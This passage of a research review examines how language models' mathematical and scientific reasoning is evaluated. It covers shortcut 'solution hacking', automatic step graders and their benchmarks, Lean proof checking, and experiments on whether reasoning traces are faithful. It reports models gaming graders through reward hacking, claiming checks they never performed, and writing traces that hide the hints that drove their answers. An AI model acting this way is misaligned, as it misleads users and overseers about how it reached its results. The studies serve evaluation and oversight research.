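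Solution hacking differs from the unsound reasoning that Guo and colleagues counted. A numerical search can skip the derivation without containing any errors, and an honest derivation can contain a slip. When Ren and colleagues ran a step-by-step error checker on solutions with correct answers, it flagged errors in 53.0% of those without a shortcut and passed 14.7% of those with one. The failure rates from the olympiad studies and the hacking rates therefore measure different things.

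### How well the labels hold up

Experts reviewed 300 solutions to hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems, written by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The researchers deliberately included 107 solutions that an early detector had flagged, so that the experts would see enough suspicious cases. Without knowing which solutions had been flagged, the experts judged 35.2% of the 300 to be hacks (45.9% in mathematics, 33.0% in chemistry and 26.5% in physics). Because of how the researchers chose the sample, these figures don't estimate how common hacking is.

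Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, considers this validation stronger than the single-annotator labels in that study. Ren and colleagues used 21 annotators with doctoral-level expertise, written guidelines and a held-out test set. But only one expert labeled each solution, and the same expert later reviewed it, so nobody knows how often two experts would have agreed. The definition also leaves a lot to judgment, because the benchmarks don't specify which ability each question should test and the annotator has to infer it.

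The final detector is a panel of three language models that decides by majority vote. No model judges its own solutions, so when one of the three wrote the solution, the other two must both vote to flag it. The panel agreed with the experts 75.4% of the time, compared with about 65% for a detector that never flagged anything. In chemistry the panel reached 64.9%, slightly below the 67% from never flagging. It did much better in mathematics, with 79.6% against 54%.

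The panel missed 40 of the 103 hacks that the experts had identified and wrongly flagged 32 of 190 clean solutions. Ren and colleagues therefore describe all their hacking rates as lower bounds. But at these error rates, the panel undercounts hacks only if more than about 30% of solutions are hacks, and overcounts them below that. The error rates probably differ across problems, because the panel flagged only 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, well below the 17% of clean solutions it wrongly flagged in the expert comparison.

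A separate correction in the paper, based on the early detector, accounts for the unusual sample. It raises the estimates for the three models from 31% to about 37% in mathematics, from 13% to 22% in physics and from 21% to 38% in chemistry. The original estimates may therefore be too low for those models, but the correction doesn't establish a lower bound for each of the others.

### When a search is a proof

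The paper's main case study shows how debatable the boundary can be. The problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model takes the sixth root, about 200,162, and tests the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 for primality. It then multiplies runs of six consecutive primes until one gives the required product. Ren and colleagues classify this as a hack because the model used a numerical search instead of the intended derivation, and the search showed only that the candidate matched the product.

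But six consecutive primes with the correct product satisfy every condition in the problem. No other run can work, because larger primes raise the product and smaller ones lower it. The reasoning therefore seems to establish the answer. The paper's guidelines also allow a model to test candidates when this is an accepted method and the check is conclusive. The case for calling the solution a hack rests entirely on what the problem's author wanted to test, and estimating the size of the primes before searching nearby is itself reasonable number theory.

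The paper also presents trial and error on a quadratic equation as a hack. This raises the same difficulty, because the guidelines list trial roots as an example of legitimate candidate testing.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* argues that shortcuts based on sound theory are invaluable in practice but can distort a test of reasoning ability. For example, a model may be asked whether the points of a graph can be colored with two colors so that no two connected points match. If it spots a loop with an odd number of points and knows the theorem that such a loop makes this impossible, it can answer "no" at once. The answer is fully justified, but it may reflect the model's knowledge more than its ability to work through an unfamiliar problem.

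The thallium example is a better case of hacking than the primes example because the model did not rule out the alternatives. The same is true of the function problem from *Brains vs. Bytes*. An incomplete search leaves the answer unproved, whatever the question was meant to test. Calling a complete search hacking, however, depends on an assumption about the question's purpose. Reporting incomplete and complete searches separately would make the hacking rates easier to interpret.

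### Shortcuts across eleven models

Ren and colleagues ran the detector on 3,528 solutions that eleven models wrote for contest problems and for questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very difficult expert-written questions. They introduce derivation-adjusted accuracy, the share of all solutions that are both correct and free of detected shortcuts. GPT-5.5, for example, answered 48.1% correctly, and the detector flagged 21.0% of those answers. Its derivation-adjusted accuracy is 0.481 × (1 − 0.210), or 38.0%.

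| Model | Accuracy | Correct answers flagged | Derivation-adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 23.9% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% | 17.8% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 19.5% | 30.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
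| GPT-5.2 | 19.6% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 28.8% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

After the adjustment, Kimi K3 overtakes GPT-5.5, and Gemini rises from fifth to second. Part of Gemini's rise may come from the voting rule. Gemini was one of the three judges and didn't vote on its own solutions, so these were flagged only when both other judges agreed, while two votes out of three were enough for solutions by Kimi K3 or GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, the other two judges, had the same advantage.

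Hacking became more common as the problems got harder. The detector flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% of those to contest problems and 37.4% of those to HLE questions. These rates include solutions with wrong answers, even though the formal definition of a hack requires a correct one, so they don't measure the share of correct answers that came from shortcuts. Part of the increase comes from models that guessed wrong on problems they couldn't solve.

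The comparison also mixes different models, because only strong ones attempted the easy set. With only the strongest current version from each family, the rates are 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%. The increase is smaller but still clear, and it appears in all three subjects.

Difficulty isn't the only influence on the rate. It was 16% for PHYBench, a very hard physics benchmark, and 42% for the mathematics questions in HLE. Ren and colleagues suggest that the form of the answer also matters, since it is easier to search for a whole number or guess the name of a compound than to arrive at a long formula by chance. They did not test this explanation by changing the answer format.

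### Telling models not to take shortcuts

If models take shortcuts only because they are easier, they should be able to derive the same answers when told to. Ren and colleagues tested this on the three models on the panel by comparing a standard prompt with four stricter ones, with 1,008 solutions per prompt. All four stricter prompts let the model abstain if it couldn't solve the problem rigorously. The "guardrail" prompt explained that marks depended on the method but allowed exhaustive searches where appropriate. The "ban-list" prompt prohibited specific shortcuts, and the "necessity" prompt required a proof that no other answer was possible. The strictest, "pre-commit", required the model to name its method in advance and afterwards label each key step as derived or guessed.

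| Prompt | Accuracy | Derivation-adjusted accuracy | All solutions flagged | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.5% | 34.7% | 22.3% | 0% |
| Guardrail | 39.8% | 35.1% | 12.6% | 13.1% |
| Ban-list | 38.3% | 34.8% | 10.5% | 13.2% |
| Necessity | 37.6% | 34.1% | 9.6% | 16.5% |
| Pre-commit | 33.3% | 31.3% | 6.9% | 22.5% |

Under the strictest prompt, accuracy fell by 8.2 points, and derivation-adjusted accuracy fell from 34.7% to 31.3%. Ren and colleagues conclude that the models had relied on shortcuts for answers they could not derive. If the models had been able to derive those answers, derivation-adjusted accuracy should have risen.

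The strict prompt also suppressed acceptable solutions. Of the 8.2 points of accuracy lost, 4.8 came from answers that the detector would have flagged and 3.4 from answers that it would have accepted. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 16.2 points, about half of them from acceptable solutions, while Gemini lost only 3.3. The guardrail prompt is therefore more informative. It nearly halved the share of flagged solutions and left derivation-adjusted accuracy almost unchanged, while lowering accuracy by only 1.7 points.

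On easier problems, at least some models seem to have sometimes taken shortcuts under the standard prompt when they could have done the derivation. In contest mathematics, derivation-adjusted accuracy rose from 51.9% to 56.2% when the prompt required a proof that the answer was the only one possible.

Such a prompt may also lead a model to hide a shortcut. The prompts and the detector draw on the same expert labels, so a solution that follows the instructions in style is likely to score better on the detector whether or not the work behind it is real. In one solution from the labelled set, a model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime. The early detector accepted the claim, but the expert calculated that the number was 23² × 1867. Experts would need to re-mark solutions written under the strict prompts to rule this out as an explanation.

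### Whether stronger models have a smaller gap

The olympiad results suggest that the gap has shrunk a lot. In 2025 the best model earned 30% on the USAMO, and a year later GPT-5.5 earned 98% on a new set of problems. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* also reports rapid progress, but finds that even top models tend to write faulty proof steps that they reject when shown the same steps in isolation. The figures from Guo and colleagues and from *Brains vs. Bytes* describe models that are now far behind, so they shouldn't be applied to current ones.

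The trend in solution hacking is less consistent. Ren and colleagues compared successive versions of three model families on the same questions, with one outside judge for each family:

| Family | Share of solutions flagged, oldest to newest version |
|---|---|
| GPT 5.1, 5.2, 5.4 | 49.5%, 39.1%, 37.0% |
| Gemini Pro 2.5, 3, 3.1 | 20.7%, 14.9%, 13.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 | 50.3%, 43.2%, 20.4%, 35.2% |

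Shortcut rates fell steadily for GPT and Gemini, and their accuracy rose. Claude Opus improved through version 4.7, but version 4.8 took more shortcuts and was less accurate. Because the judges differ in strictness, the table can show trends within a family but can't rank the families.

Ren and colleagues report that the share of correct answers obtained by shortcuts rises steeply across the eleven models as they get weaker. This trend depends mostly on DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4.1, the two least accurate models. Among the other nine, the share ranges from 8.2% to 23.9% with no clear relation to accuracy. GPT-5.5, the most accurate model, is at 21.0%.

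The task may explain some of the difference between these results and the olympiad scores. The USAMO gives marks for proofs, whereas Ren and colleagues' standard prompt asked for full reasoning but didn't require a proof, and the benchmarks score only the answer. A model that is capable of a rigorous solution could therefore still take a shortcut.

Stronger models also reach the correct answer more often when they take shortcuts. About 7% of GPT-4.1's flagged solutions had the correct answer, compared with about 43% of Claude Opus 4.7's. Among Claude Opus 4.7's unflagged solutions, 42% had the correct answer, so a correct answer from that model was no evidence that it had avoided a shortcut.

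## Attempts to grade the steps of a solution automatically

Expert marking is too slow for large benchmarks, so researchers have built automatic graders, usually language models, that mark a solution one step at a time.

### How a step grader works

A step grader splits the solution into steps, judges each step and combines the judgments into a score. Splitting is easy when the model has numbered its steps. Otherwise, Xia and colleagues suggest cutting at line breaks or full stops, but the resulting pieces may contain several inferences or only part of one. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a language model redraw the paragraph breaks so that each step was a complete piece of reasoning.

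Xia and colleagues' grader, ReasonEval, estimates three probabilities for each step: that it is correct and useful, that it is correct but makes no progress, and that it is wrong. The step's validity is the sum of the first two, and its redundancy is the second. If the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the validity is 0.9 and the redundancy is 0.2. The whole solution gets the lowest validity and the highest redundancy among its steps.

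Other graders multiply or average the step scores, which can change the verdict. Here are two invented solutions to x² + 2x − 15 = 0, with the validity score a grader might give each step. Solution A completes the square correctly, but the grader scores its steps cautiously. Solution B contains the two sign errors that cancel out.

| Step | Solution A | Validity | Solution B | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
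| 1 | x² + 2x = 15 | 0.85 | 5 and −3 have product −15 and sum 2 | 0.95 |
| 2 | x² + 2x + 1 = 16 | 0.85 | The left side is (x − 5)(x + 3) | 0.10 |
| 3 | (x + 1)² = 16 | 0.85 | One factor must be zero | 0.95 |
| 4 | x + 1 = 4 or x + 1 = −4 | 0.85 | So x = −5 or x = 3 | 0.30 |
| 5 | The positive solution is 3 | 0.85 | The positive solution is 3 | 0.95 |

With a pass mark of 0.5, the three rules give three different results:

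| Rule | Solution A (correct) | Solution B (flawed) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.85, pass | 0.10, fail |
| Product | 0.44, fail | 0.03, fail |
| Average | 0.85, pass | 0.65, pass |

The average lets three good steps outweigh two bad ones. The product penalizes length, so a correct solution with 14 steps would fail even if every step scored 0.95. The minimum grades both solutions correctly here, but it also becomes harsher as solutions get longer. A grader that independently marks 2% of correct steps as wrong would reject 64% of flawless 50-step solutions. This is a serious problem for thinking models, whose traces can run to hundreds of steps.

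Xia and colleagues report that the minimum beats both the arithmetic and geometric averages by a large margin, but their comparison seems to contain a copying error. The figures for the minimum match those from a different task (locating the wrong step), and those for the arithmetic average match another experiment. With the scores from the paper's main results, the minimum still beats the geometric average for six of seven graders, by 0.5 to 6 points.

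ReasonEval was tested on 159 solutions that all had the right answer, 83 of which contained a wrong step. The best version scored 79.6 out of 100 at separating flawed from sound solutions, against 73.2 for GPT-4. Redundancy was harder to detect, and no version scored above 61.6. One family of models got high scores for redundancy partly because it tended to restate the problem before solving it, which a teacher might not consider a fault.

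ReasonEval flagged flawed steps in 16.7% of the correct answers from a small model with 31.0% accuracy. The rate was almost the same, 16.5%, for a larger, older model with 18.7% accuracy. Human checks of two other models came within 3 percentage points of ReasonEval's estimates. However, the researchers had used those checks to help choose the cut-off for a flawed step, so the agreement is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate. All of these models date from 2023 and early 2024.

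### Grading against a human-written skeleton

In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026) wrote a skeleton for each of 150 problems, a short list of the intermediate statements that a correct solution needs (4.65 on average). Gemini 3 Pro compares each step of a model's solution with the skeleton and accepts paraphrases. The share of accepted steps gives a score out of 10. The scoring rule then deducts up to 5 points for the first error, with a larger deduction the earlier it occurs, and up to 3 points for having more or fewer steps than the reference.

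The length penalty is 4re^r, where r is the difference in step count between the solution and the reference, divided by the reference's step count. If the reference has five steps, a flawless solution loses 2.4 points for having seven steps and the full 3 points for having eight. The paper describes the skeleton as compatible with longer reasoning, but the penalty lowers a model's score for showing more of its work.

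The paper's main comparison is between answer scores of up to 5.8 out of 10 and process scores averaging 4.36. The 5.8 is the best model's score, while 4.36 is an average over 14 models, and 30% of the process score comes from the answers. The models answered 996 of 2,100 attempts correctly, which gives an average answer score of about 4.7, so the gap between the two averages is about 0.4 points. That gap also depends on the penalties, which lowered the process scores by roughly 3 points. Without them, the average process score would have been about 7, well above the average answer score.

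Of the 996 correct answers, 66 (6.6%) had a process score of 3 or less. The researchers call these lucky guesses, though the penalties could have pushed some reasonable solutions into this group.

The skeleton also lowered agreement with human markers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the judge that used the skeleton scored 0.44, while a judge that saw only the problem and the correct answer scored 0.61. This is surprising because the human markers gave up to 7 of 10 points for covering the skeleton. The researchers suggest that the judge without a skeleton was better at recognizing valid routes that the skeleton's author had not used.

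### Checking steps against a source text

Many tasks require a model to reason from a document instead of solving a mathematics problem. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) tests whether graders can spot steps that the document doesn't support. It calls a step faithful if the document states or logically implies its claims. This differs from whether the step reflects the model's own computation.

Ten models answered questions from four sets, two that require combining facts from several passages and two taken from logic exams. People then labeled 2,044 steps in 437 solutions. Of the solutions with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the right answer.

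That figure is the share of *flawed solutions* that reached a correct answer, and Pham and colleagues deliberately chose solutions on which LLM judges had disagreed, so it doesn't mean that half of all correct answers rest on bad reasoning. Their definition also counts outside knowledge as unfaithful, so a model that correctly recalled a capital city missing from the text would have an unfaithful step. That may be the right standard in a legal or medical setting where every claim needs a source, but it is too strict as a measure of reasoning ability.

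The best grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 81.5 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms. Gemma 4 31B, which anyone can download, scored 77.5 when its prompt listed the types of error to look for but only 68.8 without that list, so a grader's score depends partly on its instructions.

### How researchers test the graders

Testing a step grader requires solutions whose errors are already known. ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, and the grader must find the earliest wrong step in each or report that there is none. The grader's score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on error-free ones. A grader that reports no errors in any solution gets 100% on the error-free solutions and 0% on the flawed ones, so its score is zero.

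The human labels also show a wrong step in 3.5% of solutions with a correct final answer to grade-school problems, 18.8% for the MATH competition set, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, another olympiad-level set. The solutions came from twelve models available in 2024, so the rise with difficulty is more informative today than the rates.

To build *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to insert errors into correct solutions. The test has 6,216 cases in nine categories, including redundancy, circular logic, contradictions and missing conditions. People scored 83.8, compared with 50 for random guessing.

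The table gives results for general language models and for process reward models, which are trained to score steps. GPRM comes from *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), published in November.

| Grader | Type | ProcessBench | PRMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | General thinking model | 87.9 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | General model | 61.9 | 66.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | Process reward model | 31.5 | 47.0 |
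| GenPRM-7B | Process reward model | 74.3 | 67.4 |
| GPRM-4B | Process reward model | 74.3 | 73.9 |
| GPRM-14B | Process reward model | 75.8 | 74.6 |

The new specialist graders still trail o1-mini, a general model from 2024, on ProcessBench. They beat it on PRMBench, perhaps because of their training. Zhang and colleagues trained GPRM on solutions with inserted errors and on PRM800K, the source of PRMBench's material. GPRM-14B also wrongly reported errors in about 22% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions. If a benchmark used it as the grader, even a perfect model would score only about 78% on such problems.

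This comparison leaves out the leading models of 2026. *MedPRMBench* (2026) tested some of them on medical reasoning in April, using a scoring method similar to PRMBench's. GPT-5.4 scored 75.4%, GPT-5.2 74.6% and Claude Opus 4.5 73.7%. A specialist medical grader detected 83.8% of the wrong steps but scored only 56.1% overall because it also marked many correct steps as wrong. Redundancy was again the hardest kind of fault for the leading models to detect.

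Many graders make the opposite mistake and accept too many wrong steps. On PRMBench, ReasonEval's 7B version accepted 95.5% of correct steps but caught only 21.2% of wrong ones. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) also finds that detecting errors in flawed solutions is generally harder than recognizing sound solutions.

A grader that is good at picking correct answers can still be poor at grading steps. Song and colleagues had seven graders choose the best of eight candidate solutions. The graders' success at picking correct answers had almost no relation to their PRMBench scores. Math-Shepherd had the lowest PRMBench score but picked more correct answers than the grader with the highest score. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the two abilities separately.

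### Corrected mistakes and missing steps

Thinking models often make a mistake and then correct it. A model might write (x − 5)(x + 3), multiply the brackets out, find that the middle term is wrong and switch to (x + 5)(x − 3). Its final derivation is sound, but a grader that scores a solution by its lowest-scoring step will fail it because of the first attempt.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much a grader improves when it is also given the steps that follow the one it is grading. Given only the earlier steps, it located the first error correctly in 49.2% of cases and misplaced it in 37.6%. With the later steps included, it misplaced the error in 15.7% of cases, largely because it stopped penalizing detours that the solver later used. An evaluator must still decide whether a corrected mistake should lower the score. It probably shouldn't if the user will see only the final solution.

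Uncorrected mistakes also make it unclear how to grade the steps that follow. If a solution gives x = 2 instead of 3, the next steps may apply valid algebra to the wrong number. These steps follow from the earlier ones but are part of a failed argument. *ProcessBench* therefore requires only the earliest error to be identified.

Missing steps are hard to grade because there is no line to mark. Someone who writes "x² + 2x − 15 = 0, so x = 3 or −5" may have factored mentally or copied the answer. How much a solution may omit depends on the reader, since a mathematician needs less detail than a schoolchild. ProcessBench counts missing justification as an error when it affects the solution's validity, but annotators must decide when it does. On PRMBench, GPRM-14B scored 65.9 on missing conditions and 80.3 on statements that contradict known facts. People scored 81.6 and 84.8, respectively.

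### Using several reference solutions

Grading against a skeleton from one solution can penalize someone who took another valid route. PRMBench has a category of alternative correct solutions, but those cases contain no errors, so a grader that accepts everything gets full marks. Most graders score above 90 in this category, including MetaMath-7B, which scored 98.0 despite doing slightly worse than random guessing on the whole test.

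Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, used several reference solutions for each problem, taken from an online mathematics forum. Their system uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to:

1. group the reference solutions by method;
2. find the group closest to the solution being graded;
3. break the reference into its main ideas and smaller steps;
4. divide 7 points among them to make a rubric;
5. grade the solution against that rubric.

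They compared the system with a single prompt that asked the same model to find errors and assign a mark. The average error, in points out of 7, fell with each addition:

| Method | Olympiad solutions from MathArena | IMO shortlist solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| Reference solution added | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| Reference solution and rubric | 1.49 | 1.26 |
| Rubric based on milestones | 1.26 | 1.20 |

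On the MathArena set, most of the gain came from the rubric. Repeating the single prompt and averaging the marks did not produce a similar gain, which suggests that extra computation wasn't the cause. The last version uses milestones, which are intermediate results that the solver has proved by any method, so it depends less on the exact route.

The baseline was weak, however. The single prompt came within one point of the human mark for 32% of the MathArena solutions, while always guessing the most common mark would have done so for 56%. It separated complete solutions from incomplete ones fairly well, but it almost never gave less than 3 points, even for worthless attempts. The references and rubrics therefore mainly improved the grading of partial credit.

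The system also needs a reference for the solver's method. It matches a new method to the nearest known group and treats a contradiction with the reference as an error. Mahdavi and colleagues did not report separate results for solutions with unusual methods, so the study doesn't show how well the grouping keeps them from being wrongly marked down.

### The case against step grading

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried step-level rewards while developing its thinking model R1 and then abandoned them. Its report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), is the best-known practical argument against them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarizes the reasons:

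- It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct.
- A model that scores steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking", meaning that the model in training learns to please the grader without reasoning better.
- The grader needs retraining, which adds work.

DeepSeek's report illustrates reward hacking with a different kind of grader, one that scored helpfulness. During training, the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell.

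The difficulties of defining and judging steps apply equally to testing, and even experts often disagree. For ProcessBench, up to five people with doctoral-level mathematical expertise marked each solution using a reference solution. The researchers still discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three annotators agreed on the first error. The remaining solutions are therefore probably easier to grade than those found in practice. Reward hacking is less of a concern if developers use a step grader only for occasional tests, but it becomes a concern if they train or select models to score well on it.

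The extra cost of labeling steps is also hard to avoid. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) finds that step annotations remain particularly important for ProcessBench, and that a grader trained on automatically generated labels does very poorly.

Some newer evidence contradicts DeepSeek's conclusion about training. Pham and colleagues trained three small models with a reward for correct answers, then added a reward for faithful steps. The added reward raised answer scores for all three models on both types of task, by 0.4 to 3.3 points. Faithfulness also improved, from 63.6 to 74.6 for the smallest model according to one judge. The faithfulness result is less convincing because the judges came from the same model families that had labeled the training data for the step grader. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* warns that such a test is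 circular. The gains in answer scores don't have this problem, and they show that step rewards can help small models on short, text-based tasks, a much narrower setting than DeepSeek's.

Step graders are most useful for finding suspicious solutions for a person to check. They still make too many errors to rank leading models that are only a few points apart.

### Machine-checked proof

Formal proof avoids many of these problems by requiring the derivation itself as the answer. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, the author writes both the theorem and its proof as code. A small program called the kernel then accepts the proof only if every inference follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier theorems.

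For the quadratic, the theorem could be that if x is positive and x² + 2x − 15 = 0, then x = 3. Lean would accept a proof by factoring or by completing the square, but not one that relied on the false factoring (x − 5)(x + 3). Substituting 3 into the equation would not be enough either, because it doesn't rule out other positive solutions.

Lean needs no reference solution, so it doesn't penalize an unfamiliar approach. The solver can't leave out a necessary step, although automated tools can fill in routine ones. False starts don't affect the grade because Lean's kernel checks only the finished proof. But that also means Lean doesn't grade the reasoning trace, which could be full of mistakes.

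If someone translates a problem into Lean incorrectly, Lean can accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Questions that ask for an answer need particular care. For "find all functions with this property", the useless reply "all functions with this property" is trivially correct unless the formal task restricts the form of the answer.

Solution hacking is still possible, since a model could write a complete search for the six consecutive primes as a valid proof. Lean doesn't give partial credit, and it accepts a correct but repetitive proof as readily as an elegant one.

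The method works best for mathematics and for programs with an exact specification. Even there, Mahdavi and colleagues note that formal material is scarce and hard for people to read. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* adds that proof assistants are hard to apply to ordinary-language problems that depend on intuition or unstated constraints. In medicine, law or history, Lean could check whether a conclusion follows from formal premises, but not whether a scan shows a tumor, a witness is reliable or a passage supports a claim.

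## Experiments on whether written reasoning is the reasoning that was used

Even a perfect step grader can only verify that the written steps are valid, not that the model used them to reach its answer. A model that remembered from training that the answer to the quadratic was 3 could still write a flawless factorization first. Methods for tracing a model's internal computation have so far worked only in small case studies, so most researchers test faithfulness by experiment. They add something to the question and check whether the trace mentions it, or they alter the trace and check whether the answer changes.

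### Planting a hint in the question

In a hint experiment, a model answers the same multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint. Suppose it first answers B to a biology question, then switches to C when researchers add that a Stanford professor of biology believes the answer is C. The researchers count the reasoning trace as faithful if it gives the professor's opinion as a reason, and as unfaithful if it argues for C from biology alone, because it then leaves out what probably changed the answer.

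Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), before thinking models existed. They added biasing features to prompts, such as worked examples whose correct answers followed a positional pattern. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that these features changed the final answers but none of the traces mentioned them, so the traces could not fully explain the answers.

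*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Anthropic, 2025) applied the method to thinking models. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), that study planted six types of hint in questions from MMLU, a broad exam set, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. When training with rewards led models to exploit hints more often, their reasoning still mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

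Guessing can distort such figures when the hint gives the right answer, because a model may find that answer on a second try without the hint. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, describes this flaw in an earlier Anthropic test. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 198 GPQA questions twice with no hint, and on the second try the model correctly answered 16 of the 52 questions it had first got wrong. Anthropic's later study corrected for random guessing, but METR notes that the correction assumes the model guesses evenly among all the options.

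Young avoided the problem by pointing every hint at a wrong answer. He tested 12 open-weight thinking models, including several released in late 2025 or early 2026. The text hints changed the answer to the suggested one in 10,276 runs, about a third of the total. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the trace as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate was 79.4% for a leaked answer key, 53.9% for a professor's opinion, and 35.5% for an answer the model had supposedly given earlier.

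For DeepSeek-R1, Young's figure was 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's. He suggests more explicit hints, a more lenient judge and an update to the model as possible reasons. The choice of judge has a large effect. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) graded the same 10,276 traces in three ways. A keyword search counted 74.4% as faithful, the same search with a panel of language models for unclear cases counted 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 counted 69.7%. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the panel method gave 97.3% and Sonnet 53.9%, mainly because Sonnet required the argument to depend on the hint, while a keyword match needed only a mention. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first by one of these two methods and seventh by the other.

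*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a trace can leave out a hint and still be faithful. A person who hears an expert's opinion may look harder for arguments that support it, find some and write down only those. The written account is then incomplete, but every reason in it may have contributed to the person's conclusion.

For benchmarks, correct hints, such as answers that leaked into the training data, are a greater worry than wrong ones. An argument for a wrong answer must contain a mistake that a careful step grader could find, but an argument for a leaked correct answer may contain none.

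### Asking the same question in reverse

Planted hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, used ordinary yes-or-no questions and asked each one in both directions. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it again answered no 126 times out of 200. This time it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each trace looks reasonable alone, so a reader can see the inconsistency only by comparing them.

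The full test covered 15 models and 4,834 pairs of questions. A pair counted as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the difference matched the model's general lean toward yes or no on similar questions. The share of unfaithful pairs was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of the pairs were still ambiguous after filtering, so ambiguity alone might explain the lowest rates.

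Rewording a question might also lead a model to recall different facts, which would make its answers inconsistent without making its traces unfaithful. But in some of the unfaithful pairs (a median of 18% across eight models), the model kept the same facts and changed only its argument.

The researchers also found bad arguments behind correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. One problem asks for which n there are positive integers a, b and c with 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ. The answer is n = 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking turned off, tried one set of numbers for n = 2, then claimed that a "careful examination" had ruled out every n from 2 upward. The trace contained no such examination, and in a separate chat the same model judged the step invalid. Models with thinking turned on took fewer of these shortcuts.

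### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the trace

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed the reasoning traces. They ran a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model on eight multiple-choice tests. In one question, 30% of "Huhulians" own at least one TV, and 24% of those own at least four. The model had to find the share of all Huhulians who own at least four. It multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and correctly chose 7.2%.

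To test whether a model needs its trace, the researchers cut the trace off after each sentence and asked for an answer immediately. If the model already answered 7.2% before writing the multiplication, that step probably didn't determine the answer.

They also replaced a sentence with one that contained a mistake and let the model continue. In the TV example, they changed 24% to 20%. The model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The planted error had changed the answer, so the model was using the text. (The paper presents 4.67% as the closest option to 6%, but the correct 7.2% is slightly closer.)

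In another test, a language model reworded the start of the trace to check whether the exact phrasing carried information that a human reader would miss. Accuracy barely changed. Replacing the whole trace with dots gave no improvement over having no trace, so the extra computation alone didn't explain the benefit of reasoning.

The model's reliance on its trace varied widely by task. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, the trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time and raised accuracy from 28% to 43%. On three sets of science questions, it changed the answer less than 10% of the time. Without a trace, the model's accuracy on two of those sets was 82% and 96%. On seven of the eight tests, the 175-billion-parameter model relied on its trace less than a 13-billion-parameter model did. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the trace is false, because a model might go through the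 same steps internally before writing them down.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, repeated the corruption test on newer but still small models. They took solutions with correct answers, planted an error in one step and made the model continue from there. For Gemma-2-9B-IT, planted errors led to wrong answers more often on tests that the model found harder:

| Test | Model's usual accuracy | Planted errors followed by a wrong answer |
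|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning puzzles) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

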